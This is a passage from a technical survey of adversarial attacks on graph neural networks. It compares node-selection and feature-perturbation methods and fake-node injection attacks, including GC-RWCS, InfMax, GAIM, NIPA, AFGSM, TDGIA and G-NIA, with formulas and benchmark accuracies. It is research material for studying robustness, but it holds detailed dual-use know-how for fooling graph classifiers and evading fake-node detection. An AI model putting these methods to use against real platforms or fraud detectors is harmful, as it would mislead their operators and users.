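The attacker doesn't know C, but C is the same for every node, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The attacker can therefore rank each node i by the sum of column i of Mᴸ, which Ma and colleagues called the random-walk column sum (RWCS). If one walker starts at every node, the RWCS of node i is the expected number of walkers at i after L steps. PageRank is similar but uses an endless walk with restarts.

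With one-step walks, each neighbour j adds 1/|Nⱼ| to a node's score, so the highest-scoring nodes have many neighbours with few other links.

The third assumption is crude because models tend to make more mistakes on nodes with few links, as in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

### Why the loss rises faster than the error rate

Ma and colleagues first tried RWCS against a GCN on Citeseer. As they increased ε, the loss on the test papers rose almost linearly, so the first-order approximation worked well, but accuracy soon stopped falling.

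A wrong prediction counts once in the error rate, however wrong it is, while its loss can keep growing. RWCS adds up influence without asking whether a target is already lost, so it can favour several nodes that all push the same targets. The loss in the derivation makes this worse. For each node it is the highest class score minus the score of the true class, which is zero whenever the model is right. To first order, only nodes that the model already gets wrong contribute to it. (The loss in the experiment was cross-entropy, which also responds to correct predictions.)

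The paper's theoretical explanation is diminishing returns. A set function is submodular if adding a node to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. Ma and colleagues proved that the error rate is approximately submodular if the change is strong enough that, for nearly every target lost to a group of altered nodes, altering one member of the group would have been enough. The share of such targets must exceed r/(r + 1), where r is the number of altered nodes, which is 96% for 27 nodes and 99.5% for 197. Few real attacks are likely to meet that condition exactly, but it motivates the sensible rule of no longer spending effort on a target once it is probably lost.

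Their corrected method, GC-RWCS (greedily corrected RWCS), works as follows:

1. Compute Mᴸ with L = 4. In each row j, set the 30 largest non-zero entries to 1 and the rest to 0. A 1 in column i now means that i is among the 30 nodes with the most influence on j.
2. Score each permitted node by its column sum, which is the number of targets it is likely to affect.
3. Choose the node with the highest score, and strike it and its direct neighbours off the list of candidates.
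4. Set to zero the row of every target for which the chosen node had a 1, as if the model now misclassified all of them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set has r nodes.

On Citeseer, the GCN's accuracy was 75.1% without an attack. When the attacker could not perturb the top 10% of nodes, accuracy fell to 71.3% with random selection, 69.9% with RWCS and 65.1% with GC-RWCS. As ε grew, GC-RWCS reduced accuracy the most and raised the loss the least of the methods compared. The attacker does not need to know how many layers the model has, because accuracies for walk lengths from three to seven typically differed by less than two points, both for a two-layer GCN and for seven-layer networks.

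### A threshold for every node

The cut-off of 30 and the removal of neighbours are rules of thumb. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, derived a method from the error rate itself. They kept the assumption about ReLUs, under which the effects of several altered nodes simply add up. Writing Bⱼᵢ for [Mᴸ]ⱼᵢ and S for the set of altered nodes, the model misclassifies node j when

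```
Σ_{i in S} B_ji  >  θ_j

where θ_j = (lead of the true class over its rival before the attack)
            / (shift towards the rival if ε reached j at full weight)
```

Suppose the true class leads by 1.5 and ε at full weight would cut that lead by 6. Then θⱼ is 1.5/6 = 0.25, so the attack succeeds if a random walk starting at j has more than a 25% chance of ending at an altered node.

Choosing which nodes to alter is a version of influence maximisation, a problem from the study of social networks. The goal there is to choose a few people to persuade so that as many others as possible follow. Each person follows once the combined influence of persuaded acquaintances reaches a personal threshold. New followers then persuade others, whereas in the attack influence passes only once, from altered nodes to targets, because a wrong prediction for one node does not change the features its neighbours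 receive.

Two obstacles remain. The attacker doesn't know the thresholds, which depend on the model's weights, and even with known thresholds the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that always finds the best set. Ma and colleagues dealt with both by treating the thresholds as random. If Fⱼ(x) is the probability that θⱼ is below x, the expected number of errors is

```
h(S) = Σ_j F_j( Σ_{i in S} B_ji )
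```

If each Fⱼ is concave above zero, the same extra influence adds less at a target that is already heavily influenced, so h is submodular. For submodular functions, choosing the best remaining node at each step achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain. This guarantee applies to the expected errors under the assumed distribution, not to the errors of a real model.

Two choices of distribution give two rules. InfMax-Unif spreads the thresholds evenly between −b and a. The attacker then maximises the sum over all targets of

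min( Σ Bⱼᵢ , a ),

so influence counts in full up to a and not at all beyond it, while b has no effect on the choice. InfMax-Norm uses a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so that extra influence counts for gradually less. Ma and colleagues set both a and σ to 0.01. RWCS is InfMax-Unif with no cap, and GC-RWCS without the removal of neighbours is InfMax-Unif with zeros and ones in place of the probabilities.

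The distributions are only rough approximations. A negative threshold means the model is already wrong, so the normal distribution implies that half of all predictions are wrong before the attack, whereas the GCN gets 85.5% right on Cora. However, only the shape above zero affects which nodes the attacker chooses. Ma and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora 1,000 times and estimated the thresholds of 18 random papers. In most cases the density decreased above zero, as the proof requires.

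### A path of five nodes

Suppose five papers form a path, 1–2–3–4–5, and the walks have one step. Papers 1 and 5 each divide their influence between two nodes, and the other three each divide theirs among three. The first five rows of the table show how much each altered node influences each target.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
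| Target 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Target 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Target 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Target 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| RWCS score | 5/6 | 7/6 | 1 | 7/6 | 5/6 |
| Gain with a cap of 1/3, nothing chosen yet | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Gain with a cap of 1/3, node 2 chosen | 0 | – | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

RWCS gives node 4 a score of 7/6 whatever other nodes the attacker has chosen. With a cap of a = 1/3, node 4 alone adds 1/3 at each of targets 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 1. Once node 2 is in the set, target 3 is at the cap, so node 4 adds only 2/3. Node 5 would also add 2/3, and either node would bring all five targets to the cap. After nodes 2 and 4, RWCS would choose node 3, although it no longer adds anything.

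The example also shows that the greedy method can miss the best set. Nodes 2, 3 and 4 tie for first place under the cap. An attacker who starts with node 3 can reach a total of only 4/3 with two nodes, while nodes 2 and 4 together reach 5/3.

### Tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed

Ma and colleagues tested the rules in 2021 on three models: a two-layer GCN, a two-layer graph attention network (GAT) and a seven-layer JK-Net, a network that combines the outputs of all its layers. They trained on a random 60% of the nodes, tested on 20% and repeated each experiment 40 times. With the top 10% of nodes out of reach, the test accuracies in per cent included:

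| | GCN, Cora | GAT, Cora | JK-Net, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.9 | 75.0 | 85.7 |
| Random nodes | 77.6 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 69.7 | 79.1 |
| Highest permitted degree | 73.4 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 73.2 |
| RWCS | 75.7 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 69.5 | 78.1 |
| GC-RWCS | 70.0 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 70.4 |
| InfMax-Unif | 68.8 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.7 | 69.5 |
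| InfMax-Norm | 69.1 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 67.5 |

On Cora, InfMax-Unif altered 27 papers and made the GCN misclassify about 90 more of the roughly 540 test papers. Altering randomly chosen papers lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 77.6%, so nearly half of the damage came from the alteration itself rather than the choice of papers. Choosing the best-connected permitted papers lowered accuracy to 73.4%. InfMax-Unif lowered it 4.6 points further than that, but only 1.2 points further than GC-RWCS did. Both InfMax rules beat every earlier method in all but three of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and degree limit.

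RWCS did worse than random choice in 10 of the 18 combinations, including eight of the nine in which the top 30% of nodes could not be altered. The largest gap was for the GAT on Cora, with 81.9% accuracy under RWCS and 74.1% under random choice. RWCS probably did worse because it counts more influence on a target than is needed, which the cap is meant to prevent. A node surrounded by papers with hardly any other links gets a high score because its influence on each of them is far greater than necessary. In the path, for example, node 2 gets credit for 1/2 at target 1, although 1/3 would be enough. On a small artificial graph with four communities, Ma and colleagues also saw that the more successful methods spread the altered nodes more evenly.

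On Cora, the GCN was more robust than the other two models. Depth may explain why JK-Net was less robust, since a change can travel seven steps in it, but it doesn't explain the GAT's result, since the GAT has two layers like the GCN. Perhaps the GAT's learned edge weights give altered nodes disproportionate influence.

### How much the attacker has to know

The 2020 paper by Ma and colleagues describes an attacker without the model's weights, its predictions or the training labels. However, they used gradients from the model under attack to choose which features ε should change. They averaged the gradients over all nodes, kept the 2% of features with the largest averages and used the sign of each average to set the direction of the change. They argued that anyone familiar with the subject would usually have such coarse information.

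The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* in 2020 and published the paper's four reviews. One reviewer objected that the method was "not truly black-box". The same reviewer saw applying the same change to every node as a limitation and thought that changes tailored to each node could do more harm. Another questioned the theory's assumptions and saw only minor improvements over the simple baselines in many of the tests. The meta-reviewer recognised the approach as novel, but called the experiments the paper's main weakness and doubted that an attacker could perturb 1% of the nodes. On a platform with 100 million users, 1% would be a million accounts, far more than the "few bot accounts" that motivated the work.

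The 2021 experiments partly answered the first objection. Ma and colleagues trained 20 proxy GCNs on each dataset, using different splits from those of the victim models. They kept features for which at least 80% of the proxies agreed on the direction, then selected those with the largest average gradients, up to 2% of all features. This procedure did not use the victim models, but it requires the attacker to have the features and many of the labels of the same graph. An attacker with 20 trained GCNs could also use them to test which nodes do the most damage, without any theory of random walks. The experiments therefore support only the narrower claim that choosing the nodes requires nothing beyond the graph's structure.

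In 2020, Ma and colleagues also ran a small test without proxies. They generated two artificial graphs with 3,000 nodes and ten features and told the attacker a couple of the features that mattered most for the labels. With the top 10% of nodes out of reach, GC-RWCS reduced a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0% on one graph and from 85.2% to 77.5% on the other, while random choice reduced it to 79.3% and 82.4%. Outside knowledge can evidently be enough, but naming a couple of important features out of ten is much easier than naming 28 important words out of Cora's 1,433.

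The changes were unrealistic. On Cora, ε alters 28 entries, while an average paper contains fewer than 20 of the dictionary's words. Each entry records only whether a word is present, but the attacks changed entries by 1 in 2020 and by 10 in 2021. No text could produce an entry around 10, or the negative entry that results from subtracting from the entry for an absent word. The larger changes probably also explain why the GCN's accuracy on Cora under GC-RWCS was 78.5% in 2020 but 70.0% in 2021, even though the attacker then had less access to the model.

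### One altered node against one target

In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) altered the features of one node to make the model misclassify another. They imagined a user who joins a social network, behaves normally for a while and then publishes a carefully worded post that causes the platform to block someone else.

Finkelshtein and colleagues' attacker computes gradients through the model or through an imitation of it. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack flips the entry for the word with the largest gradient, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. The budget is 1% of the dictionary, or 14 words on Cora and 37 on Citeseer. They meant to keep the budget below the number of words in an average paper, but on Citeseer that average is only about 33. Entries stay at 0 or 1, so an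 attacker could in principle produce the changes by adding and deleting words in a paper.

They attacked each test paper separately, with its own altered node. The figures below are the percentages of test papers that the GCN still classified correctly after these attacks, so they don't measure the effect of one altered node on the whole graph.

| Altered node | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
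| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| Random node within reach of the target | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 |
| Random node at least two steps away | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| Node with the largest gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 |
| Target's neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 |
| The target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 |

The best rule for choosing an indirect attacker on these graphs is to take the target's neighbour with the fewest links, which requires no model. This works because the GCN gives more weight to a neighbour that has few other links, as with the links that Nettack adds. For an attack on the whole graph, a node with many neighbours is the better choice, because each neighbour is another possible victim.

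Misleading words in a node's features do much more harm than missing ones. When Finkelshtein and colleagues blanked all the features of a random node on Pubmed, accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.8%. Using more attacker nodes lowered accuracy steadily, to 69.9% with two random nodes and 59.7% with five.

The paper's abstract goes beyond these results, stating that an attacker can force any target into a chosen class. In the experiments on the GCN, this was far harder than simply causing a misclassification. A random attacker node succeeded for 9.1% of targets on Cora, 12.7% on Pubmed and 21.6% on Citeseer. Using the least-connected neighbour instead raised the rates to 17.0%, 17.2% and 30.9%.

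### Choosing nodes and words together

*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses tailored changes like those the NeurIPS reviewer suggested, and chooses nodes and feature changes in one procedure. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN without ReLUs, as Nettack does, and uses the same feature gradient to find the best change to node i for moving a nearby target j from its predicted class to another. The attack raises a feature to the top of its permitted range if its gradient is positive and lowers it to the bottom if the gradient is negative. It keeps only the changes with the largest effect, up to 2% of all features on the citation graphs. For 0/1 features, the ends of the range are 0 and 1, so the altered features remain valid.

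If this change flips j on the surrogate, j counts as vulnerable to i. The score of node i is the largest number of vulnerable targets that it can push into the same class. The targets must share a class because node i can have only one set of words, and words that push one target towards genetics may undo the push of another towards neural networks. The attacker builds the final change from the features that occur most often in the solutions for the individual targets. These solutions overlap heavily, as Yang and colleagues noticed, because a target's position affects the size of the gradient but not which words favour one class over another. As in GC-RWCS, each target counts towards only one node's score.

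Yang and colleagues averaged results over 20 trials, altering 1% of nodes and excluding the top 10% from attack. GAIM reduced the GCN's accuracy from 86.3% to 67.6% on Cora and from 85.0% to 61.1% on Pubmed, while the simple degree rule reduced it to 80.0% and 74.3%. GAIM was the strongest attack in eight of the nine combinations of model and citation graph. The exception was the GAT on Cora, where accuracy was 61.2% under GAIM and 52.7% under InfMax-Unif. Tailoring the change to each node accounts for much of GAIM's advantage. When GAIM applied one shared change to all nodes, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 77.7% instead of 67.4%. Over all nine combinations, a shared change weakened the attack by 7.4 points on average, and dropping the one-class restriction weakened it by 4.1.

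The same experiments cast doubt on the earlier selection rules. GC-RWCS and both InfMax rules did worse than random choice for the GCN on Cora and for all three models on Pubmed. For the GAT on Pubmed, accuracy was 66.1% after perturbing random nodes and 78.5% after perturbing those chosen by InfMax-Unif, compared with 72.8% and 53.7% in the 2021 experiments. Yang and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their version of the shared change may have been weaker. A weaker change means higher thresholds, and a cap of 0.01 would then make the attacker spread influence too thinly to flip any node's prediction. Ma and colleagues had found that uncapped RWCS sometimes beat InfMax-Unif when the change was very small, and RWCS also beat it in the GAIM experiments for the GCN on both Cora and Pubmed. The ranking of the rules therefore seems to depend on the size of the change.

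GAIM also runs on graphs that are too large for Yang and colleagues' implementations of the random-walk methods. On Reddit, a graph with 232,965 nodes, altering 0.1% of the nodes reduced a GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%. Reddit's features have no natural limits, so the attack could set any of them to the smallest or largest value in the data. Yang and colleagues attribute the large drop to this wide range.

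### Who can alter an existing node

*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) studies node selection in sensor networks. The attacker alters the features of a limited number of sensors so that a detector misjudges another one. One useful control keeps the method of changing features but uses Nettack's way of choosing which sensors to alter, so any difference in results must come from the choice of nodes. GAIM's main comparison with earlier methods changes both the choice of nodes and the method of changing features.

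All these attacks require control over existing nodes, which is the usual objection to modification. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls the attack by Finkelshtein and colleagues unrealistic for this reason. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) attacks edges because someone trying to deceive a bank's fraud detector can simulate transactions more easily than they can change a customer's age.

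The objection is weaker for attackers who alter only their own nodes, such as a user who rewrites a profile or an author who revises a preprint. But these attackers cannot choose their place in the graph, so the random-node results of Finkelshtein and colleagues, a loss of nine points on Cora and four on Pubmed, are the best guide to what they could achieve. The much larger losses in Finkelshtein and colleagues' other tests, and in the GAIM tests, require control over particular nodes that usually belong to someone else.

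An attacker who adds a node can choose freely where to connect it. Like RWCS, *PEANUT* (2026) exploits the graph's structure without access to the model, but it injects nodes. In a brief side experiment on Pubmed, Finkelshtein and colleagues gave each target one new neighbour with no other links and optimised the new node's features. The GCN's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 10.1%, compared with 66.0% when they perturbed the best-placed existing neighbour.

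## The first attacks that add nodes, 2018 to 2021

The attacks on existing nodes did the most damage when the attacker controlled one particular neighbour of the target, but someone else usually controls that neighbour. An attacker can avoid this problem by adding a node, which takes only a new account or a fake paper. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) argued this for social networks in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, and Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argued it for citation graphs in *TDGIA*.

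The argument is weaker where links need consent. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) noted in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker on Facebook also has to get real members to link to the fake profiles.

A new node starts with no words or links, so the attacker must choose all of them. The methods below differ mainly in how the attacker makes these choices and in whether the owner retrains the model afterwards.

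### Greedy fake nodes

The attacker in the 2018 paper knows the GCN's weights. The attack starts with fake nodes that have no words and no links. In each round, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible link and word would raise an attack score, then adds the best link and the best word. The attack score is the gap between the highest class score and the true class's score, summed over all targets. A correctly classified target contributes zero, so the score as written can't guide an attack on a single target that the model still classifies correctly. The code presumably handles this case differently.

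A second version, Greedy-GAN, is designed to make the fake nodes look real. It adds a discriminator, a small neural network trained to distinguish real nodes from fake ones by their features. The attack alternates between making 100 greedy changes, now also chosen to make the discriminator classify fake nodes as real, and training the discriminator for ten steps.

When Wang and colleagues attacked one target at a time, adding three fake nodes with about five links each, the GCN classified only 8% of targets correctly on Cora and 9% on Citeseer. To attack 100 random targets at once, they added fake nodes equal to 2.5% of the graph, with ten links each on average. Accuracy on the targets fell from 81% to 3% on Cora and from 73% to 4% on Citeseer, while random fake nodes left it at 79% and 69%. Retraining the GCN on the altered graph raised accuracy only to 4% and 8%.

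This budget is generous. On Cora, it amounts to about 68 fake papers and 680 links for 100 targets. If all the links go to targets, each target gets nearly seven fake neighbours, compared with four real neighbours for an average Cora paper.

Greedy-GAN did about as much damage as the plain greedy attack, and its fake nodes were harder to detect. On Cora, a classifier detected them with an F1 score of 0.47, compared with 0.67 for the greedy attack's nodes, where 1 is perfect detection. But Wang and colleagues trained this classifier on randomly generated nodes, so a defender who had seen the attack's own fake nodes might do better.

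### NIPA: choosing links and labels by trial and error

Sun and colleagues wanted to lower accuracy on all unlabelled nodes by poisoning the training data. In their attack, NIPA (node injection poisoning attack), the fake nodes carry labels and join the training set. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels, and trains a stand-in classifier to test each step. NIPA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take:

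- **State:** the current graph, including the fake nodes and their labels. A neural network condenses this into a list of numbers.
- **Action:** the agent picks a fake node, picks any other node to link it to, and sets the fake node's label.
- **Reward:** +1 if the stand-in classifier, trained on the new graph, makes more mistakes on a validation set than before, and −1 otherwise.

The reward does not depend on the size of the change because a single link hardly affects accuracy. The agent stops when it has used up its budget of links.

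Splitting the action into three parts reduces the number of options NIPA has to score. With 28 fake nodes in Cora-ML, there are about 556,000 combinations of fake node, partner and label. NIPA uses a separate network for each part to estimate the future reward of each option, so it scores only 28 + 2,838 + 7 = 2,873 options per step.

NIPA gives each fake node the average features of the genuine nodes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and does not optimise these features. Sun and colleagues describe the result as similar to genuine features. But when the features are 0/1 word indicators, the average is close to zero for most words, so the noise is much larger than the average and produces negative and fractional entries that no paper could have.

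With fake nodes equal to 1% of the graph, each with as many links as the average node, the GCN's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.0% on Cora-ML, from 77.3% to 70.1% on Citeseer and from 85.6% to 82.4% on Pubmed. With 10%, it fell to 69.8%, 62.0% and 69.0%, respectively. At that level, even random links and labels reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to 75.6%, so well over half of the drop came from the number of fake nodes alone. Choosing the labels well lowered accuracy on Cora-ML by one to two points more than choosing them at random.

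### AFGSM: a formula for the best words and links

In *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020) returned to attacking one target at a time and looked for a faster method. Their algorithm, AFGSM (approximate fast gradient sign method), uses Nettack's linear surrogate Â²XW. The attacker trains the surrogate on the graph and the training labels, and doesn't need the victim's weights. The fake nodes have no labels, and the owner retrains the model after the attack.

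AFGSM adds one fake node at a time and assumes that it leaves the degrees of all existing nodes unchanged. If the fake node f has words x and a link to the target t, the target's score for class c becomes

```
new score  ≈  old score
              + 1/√(d_f·d_t) · Σ_u ( X_u · W_c ) / √(d_f·d_u)
              + p · ( x · W_c )

where u runs over the nodes linked to f
      W_c = the column of W for class c
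      p   = the total weight with which f's words reach the target
```

The last term determines which words to use. As with Nettack, a word helps the attack if it has a higher weight for the rival class than for the true one. This does not depend on which fake node receives the word, so AFGSM computes the list of helpful words only once. It then draws words from the list for each fake node, giving the node as many words as an average genuine paper has and combining two words only if some genuine paper contains both.

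A link from the fake node to another node u can help the attack in two ways. The words of u reach the target through the fake node, an effect given by the middle term of the formula. If u is also a neighbour of the target, the fake node's words also reach the target through u, which raises p. AFGSM adds up both effects for every u and chooses the best links.

Wang and colleagues justify the assumption about degrees by the size of the graph, but the assumption's accuracy depends on the target's degree. For a target with three neighbours, one fake link lowers the weight of each genuine link by about a tenth. The lower weights can't change which words are helpful, and they probably change the ranking of links little, because nearly all the signals reaching the target weaken by the same proportion.

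In the experiments, each target had a budget of ten fake nodes and 20 links. Wang and colleagues chose 50 targets per graph in the same way as in the Nettack experiment, but with 30 random ones instead of 20. After retraining, the GCN classified these shares correctly:

| | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Random fake nodes | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
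| Nettack, adapted to fake nodes | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| AFGSM | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| AFGSM, surrogate retrained after each fake node | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The main advantage of AFGSM over Nettack is speed. The strongest attack in the comparison, Meta-attack, accounts for the effect of retraining when it computes its gradients. It reduced the share of targets classified correctly to 0.10 on Citeseer and 0.19 on Cora, but it took up to 3,000 times as long as AFGSM and could not handle graphs with more than about 13,000 nodes. AFGSM ran on a sample of Reddit with 149,177 nodes, where it chose only the links and had a budget that grew with the target's degree. It reduced the share classified correctly from 0.86 to 0.57.

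AFGSM was much weaker when the fake nodes had features sampled from genuine nodes instead of optimised ones. Links had mattered more than words for Nettack, because it can change only a few words of an existing paper, while an attacker who adds a fake paper can choose all of its words. AFGSM also did much less damage when the fake nodes could not link to the target directly, as when Facebook users refuse friend requests from people with whom they share no friends.

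### TDGIA and the KDD Cup

In 2020, the KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, included a contest in injection attacks. The graph had 659,574 papers, of which 50,000 were targets. After the models were trained, attackers could add up to 500 fake papers with up to 100 links each. The features were continuous, and those of fake papers had to lie between −1 and 1, while those of genuine papers ranged from −1.74 to 1.63. Attackers knew the graph and the labels of the other papers, but not the targets' labels or the models they were attacking.

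The budget allows 50,000 links, or one per target on average. Most teams spread their links evenly. Zou and colleagues concentrated them on the most vulnerable targets in TDGIA (topological defective graph injection attack), which rates each target v by

λ_v = 0.9 / √(deg(v) · d) + 0.1 / deg(v),

where deg(v) is the number of links that v has and d is the maximum for a fake node. The first term approximates the weight that a GCN gives to a link between v and a fake node with d links. The second is the weight in networks that take a plain average over neighbours. Since the attacker doesn't know which type of model the owner uses, the formula covers both. With d = 100, a target with one link gets a rating of 0.19, a target with four links 0.07, and a target with 25 links 0.022.

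TDGIA multiplies this rating by 0.33·p_v + 0.67, where p_v is the probability that a surrogate model gives to the label it predicted for v before the attack. When earlier fake nodes have already flipped a target's predicted label, p_v is low and the target's score falls by up to a third. Degree still affects the score far more. If the degree in the formula has not changed, a flipped target with one link scores about 0.13, while an intact target with four links scores 0.07.

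TDGIA adds its nodes in five batches. For each batch, it links the new nodes to the highest-scoring targets, one link per target, and then optimises the new nodes' features. It then updates the scores so that the next batch builds on the effects of the earlier ones. AFGSM works the same way but adds one node at a time, which would be too slow for 500 nodes.

To optimise the features, an attacker would normally minimise ln p, where p is the probability of the true class. (TDGIA uses the surrogate's predicted label in its place.) Zou and colleagues object that the derivative of ln p, which is 1/p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. They minimise a smoother loss instead:

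max( 4 + ln p , 0 )².

This is zero once p is below e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%, so that target no longer affects the optimisation. The change also makes sense in terms of class scores. The derivative of ln p with respect to the score of the true class is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, so the gradient does not explode there. However, a target that the model already misclassifies with p near 0 contributes a gradient close to 1 with respect to that score, while one that the model still gets right with p = 0.9 contributes only 0.1. With the smoother loss, the first contributes zero and the second about 0.8. The optimiser therefore adjusts the fake nodes' features for the targets that the attack can still flip.

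In a second smoothing step, TDGIA passes each feature value through a sine function scaled to the permitted range, which keeps the value within the range and means it can always move back from the limit. If the attack instead cut off values that were too large, the gradient beyond the limit would be zero and a feature could get stuck there.

Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA on the KDD Cup graph against the 12 best defences from the competition. They also used Reddit and ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers, each with about 50,000 targets and seven models, most of them with some protection. All attacks had 500 fake nodes and used a surrogate. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, with more weight on the models that held up best:

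| | KDD Cup graph | ogbn-arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.6 | 71.3 | 95.6 |
| SPEIT, by the winning team | 66.1 | 68.6 | 94.0 |
| Random links, optimised features | 65.0 | 68.6 | 93.8 |
| AFGSM, adapted | 64.7 | 67.0 | 93.6 |
| TDGIA | 60.5 | 58.5 | 88.1 |

TDGIA reduced the average on the KDD Cup graph by 8.1 points, more than twice the reduction from the most damaging attack submitted to the competition, which lowered the average to 64.9%. Much of this came from TDGIA's choice of links, which nearly doubled the reduction compared with spreading links evenly. Smoothing the optimisation improved the two simpler attacks by only 0.3 and 0.6 points. TDGIA worked best with a GCN as the surrogate, perhaps because many other models are variants of the GCN. With GraphSAGE, a network that aggregates neighbours differently, the reduction was only 4.9 points.

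Most of the top attacks reduced the accuracy of a plain GCN from 68.4% to below 35%, but lowered the weighted average accuracy of the competition's defences by less than four points. Layer normalisation makes a GCN much more robust by rescaling the numbers inside the network for each node, so that extreme inputs have less effect.

### One fake node and a trained generator

TDGIA's budget allows one link per target, and the influence weights suggest that a single fake neighbour can have a large effect. If the target from the earlier example, which had three neighbours, gains a fake neighbour with no other links, the fake node's words reach it with weight 0.22, compared with 0.14 for a genuine neighbour's words. With the same score gap and word weights as before, the attacker needs four misleading words in the fake node, compared with three in the target itself or five in an existing neighbour.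 An average Citeseer paper has more than 30 words, and the attacker can choose every word of a fake one.

*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* tested attacks limited to one fake node and one link per target, without retraining the model. Its first method, OPTI, uses gradients to optimise the fake node's features and link for each target. A link either exists or doesn't, so it has no gradient to follow. During optimisation, OPTI therefore adds random noise to a score for each possible link and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It picks a single link at the end. It uses the same technique for features that record whether a word is present as 0 or 1.

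When OPTI attacked a GCN, the model misclassified 100% of targets in a 10,004-node sample of Reddit, 98.6% in a 10,494-node sample of Amazon products, and 95.0% in Citeseer. These figures include nodes that the model got wrong without an attack, which made up about a fifth of the total in Citeseer.

OPTI starts from scratch for every target. The paper's second method, G-NIA (generalizable node injection attack), instead trains a generator on many targets and then applies it to new ones. The generator has two parts:

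1. The first network produces the fake node's features. Its inputs are the surrogate's internal representation of the target and the surrogate's weights for two classes, the target's current class and the wrong class it is most likely to fall into.
2. The second network scores the possible links, to the target or one of its direct neighbours. It receives the same information plus the fake node's features and the candidate's representation, so the features guide the choice of link.

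During training, the attack attaches the generated node to the graph, measures the margin by which the surrogate scores the true class above the other classes, and adjusts both networks to reduce that margin. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass for each new target. On Reddit, it took 0.0025 seconds per target, excluding training time, compared with 0.027 seconds for AFGSM and 1.17 seconds for OPTI.

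G-NIA caused errors on 99.9% of targets in Reddit and 98.8% in the product graph, almost as many as OPTI. When the second network did not receive the fake node's features, the rate on Reddit fell to 62%. Random links reduced G-NIA's effect by about half, and random features reduced it the most. The tests did not include the simplest rule, linking the fake node to the target every time. The influence weights favour this rule when there is only one link, and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, a later attack, requires this link.

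The results above come from attackers with access to the victim model. In a harder test, the attacker trained the generator on a GCN and used it, without any queries, against two other models: a GAT and APPNP, a network that spreads predictions over many steps. The percentages of misclassified targets were:

| | Reddit | Products | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, no attack | 8.5 | 24.3 | 21.1 |
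| GAT, AFGSM | 45.8 | 74.9 | 38.6 |
| GAT, G-NIA | 94.6 | 95.0 | 36.5 |
| APPNP, no attack | 6.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| APPNP, AFGSM | 33.4 | 67.7 | 30.1 |
| APPNP, G-NIA | 99.9 | 99.1 | 28.9 |

On the two graphs with continuous features, one fake node is enough to make a model misclassify almost any target, even when the attacker has never seen the model. On Citeseer, where each feature records whether a paper contains a given word, G-NIA raised the error rate of the GAT by only 15 percentage points and that of APPNP by nine. Near-total success with one fake node therefore seems to require either knowledge of the model or continuous features.

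A single fake node can also be used to attack several targets. When G-NIA attacked three nearby targets at once with a larger budget of links, it caused errors on 92.6% of targets in Reddit and 95.4% in the product graph, but only 63.5% in Citeseer.

### Why the papers' figures do not line up

The five attacks worked under different rules:

| Attack | Does the owner retrain? | Fake nodes and links | Features of fake nodes |
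|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (2018) | Tested both ways | 3 nodes with 5 links each for one target, or 2.5% of the graph with 10 links each for 100 targets | 0/1 |
| NIPA | Yes | 1% to 10% of the graph, with an average number of links | Average plus noise |
| AFGSM | Yes | 10 nodes and 20 links per target | 0/1, average number of words, no new word pairs |
| TDGIA | No | 500 nodes with up to 100 links each for about 50,000 targets | Any value in a set range |
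| G-NIA | No | 1 node and 1 link per target | Any value in the data's range, or 0/1 with the average number of words |

On Citeseer, AFGSM with ten fake nodes left 22% of targets correctly classified, while OPTI with one left 13%, even when that node could have only an average number of words. These results don't allow a fair comparison of efficiency, because AFGSM's changes had to work after the model was retrained, and the model had initially classified all of AFGSM's targets correctly.

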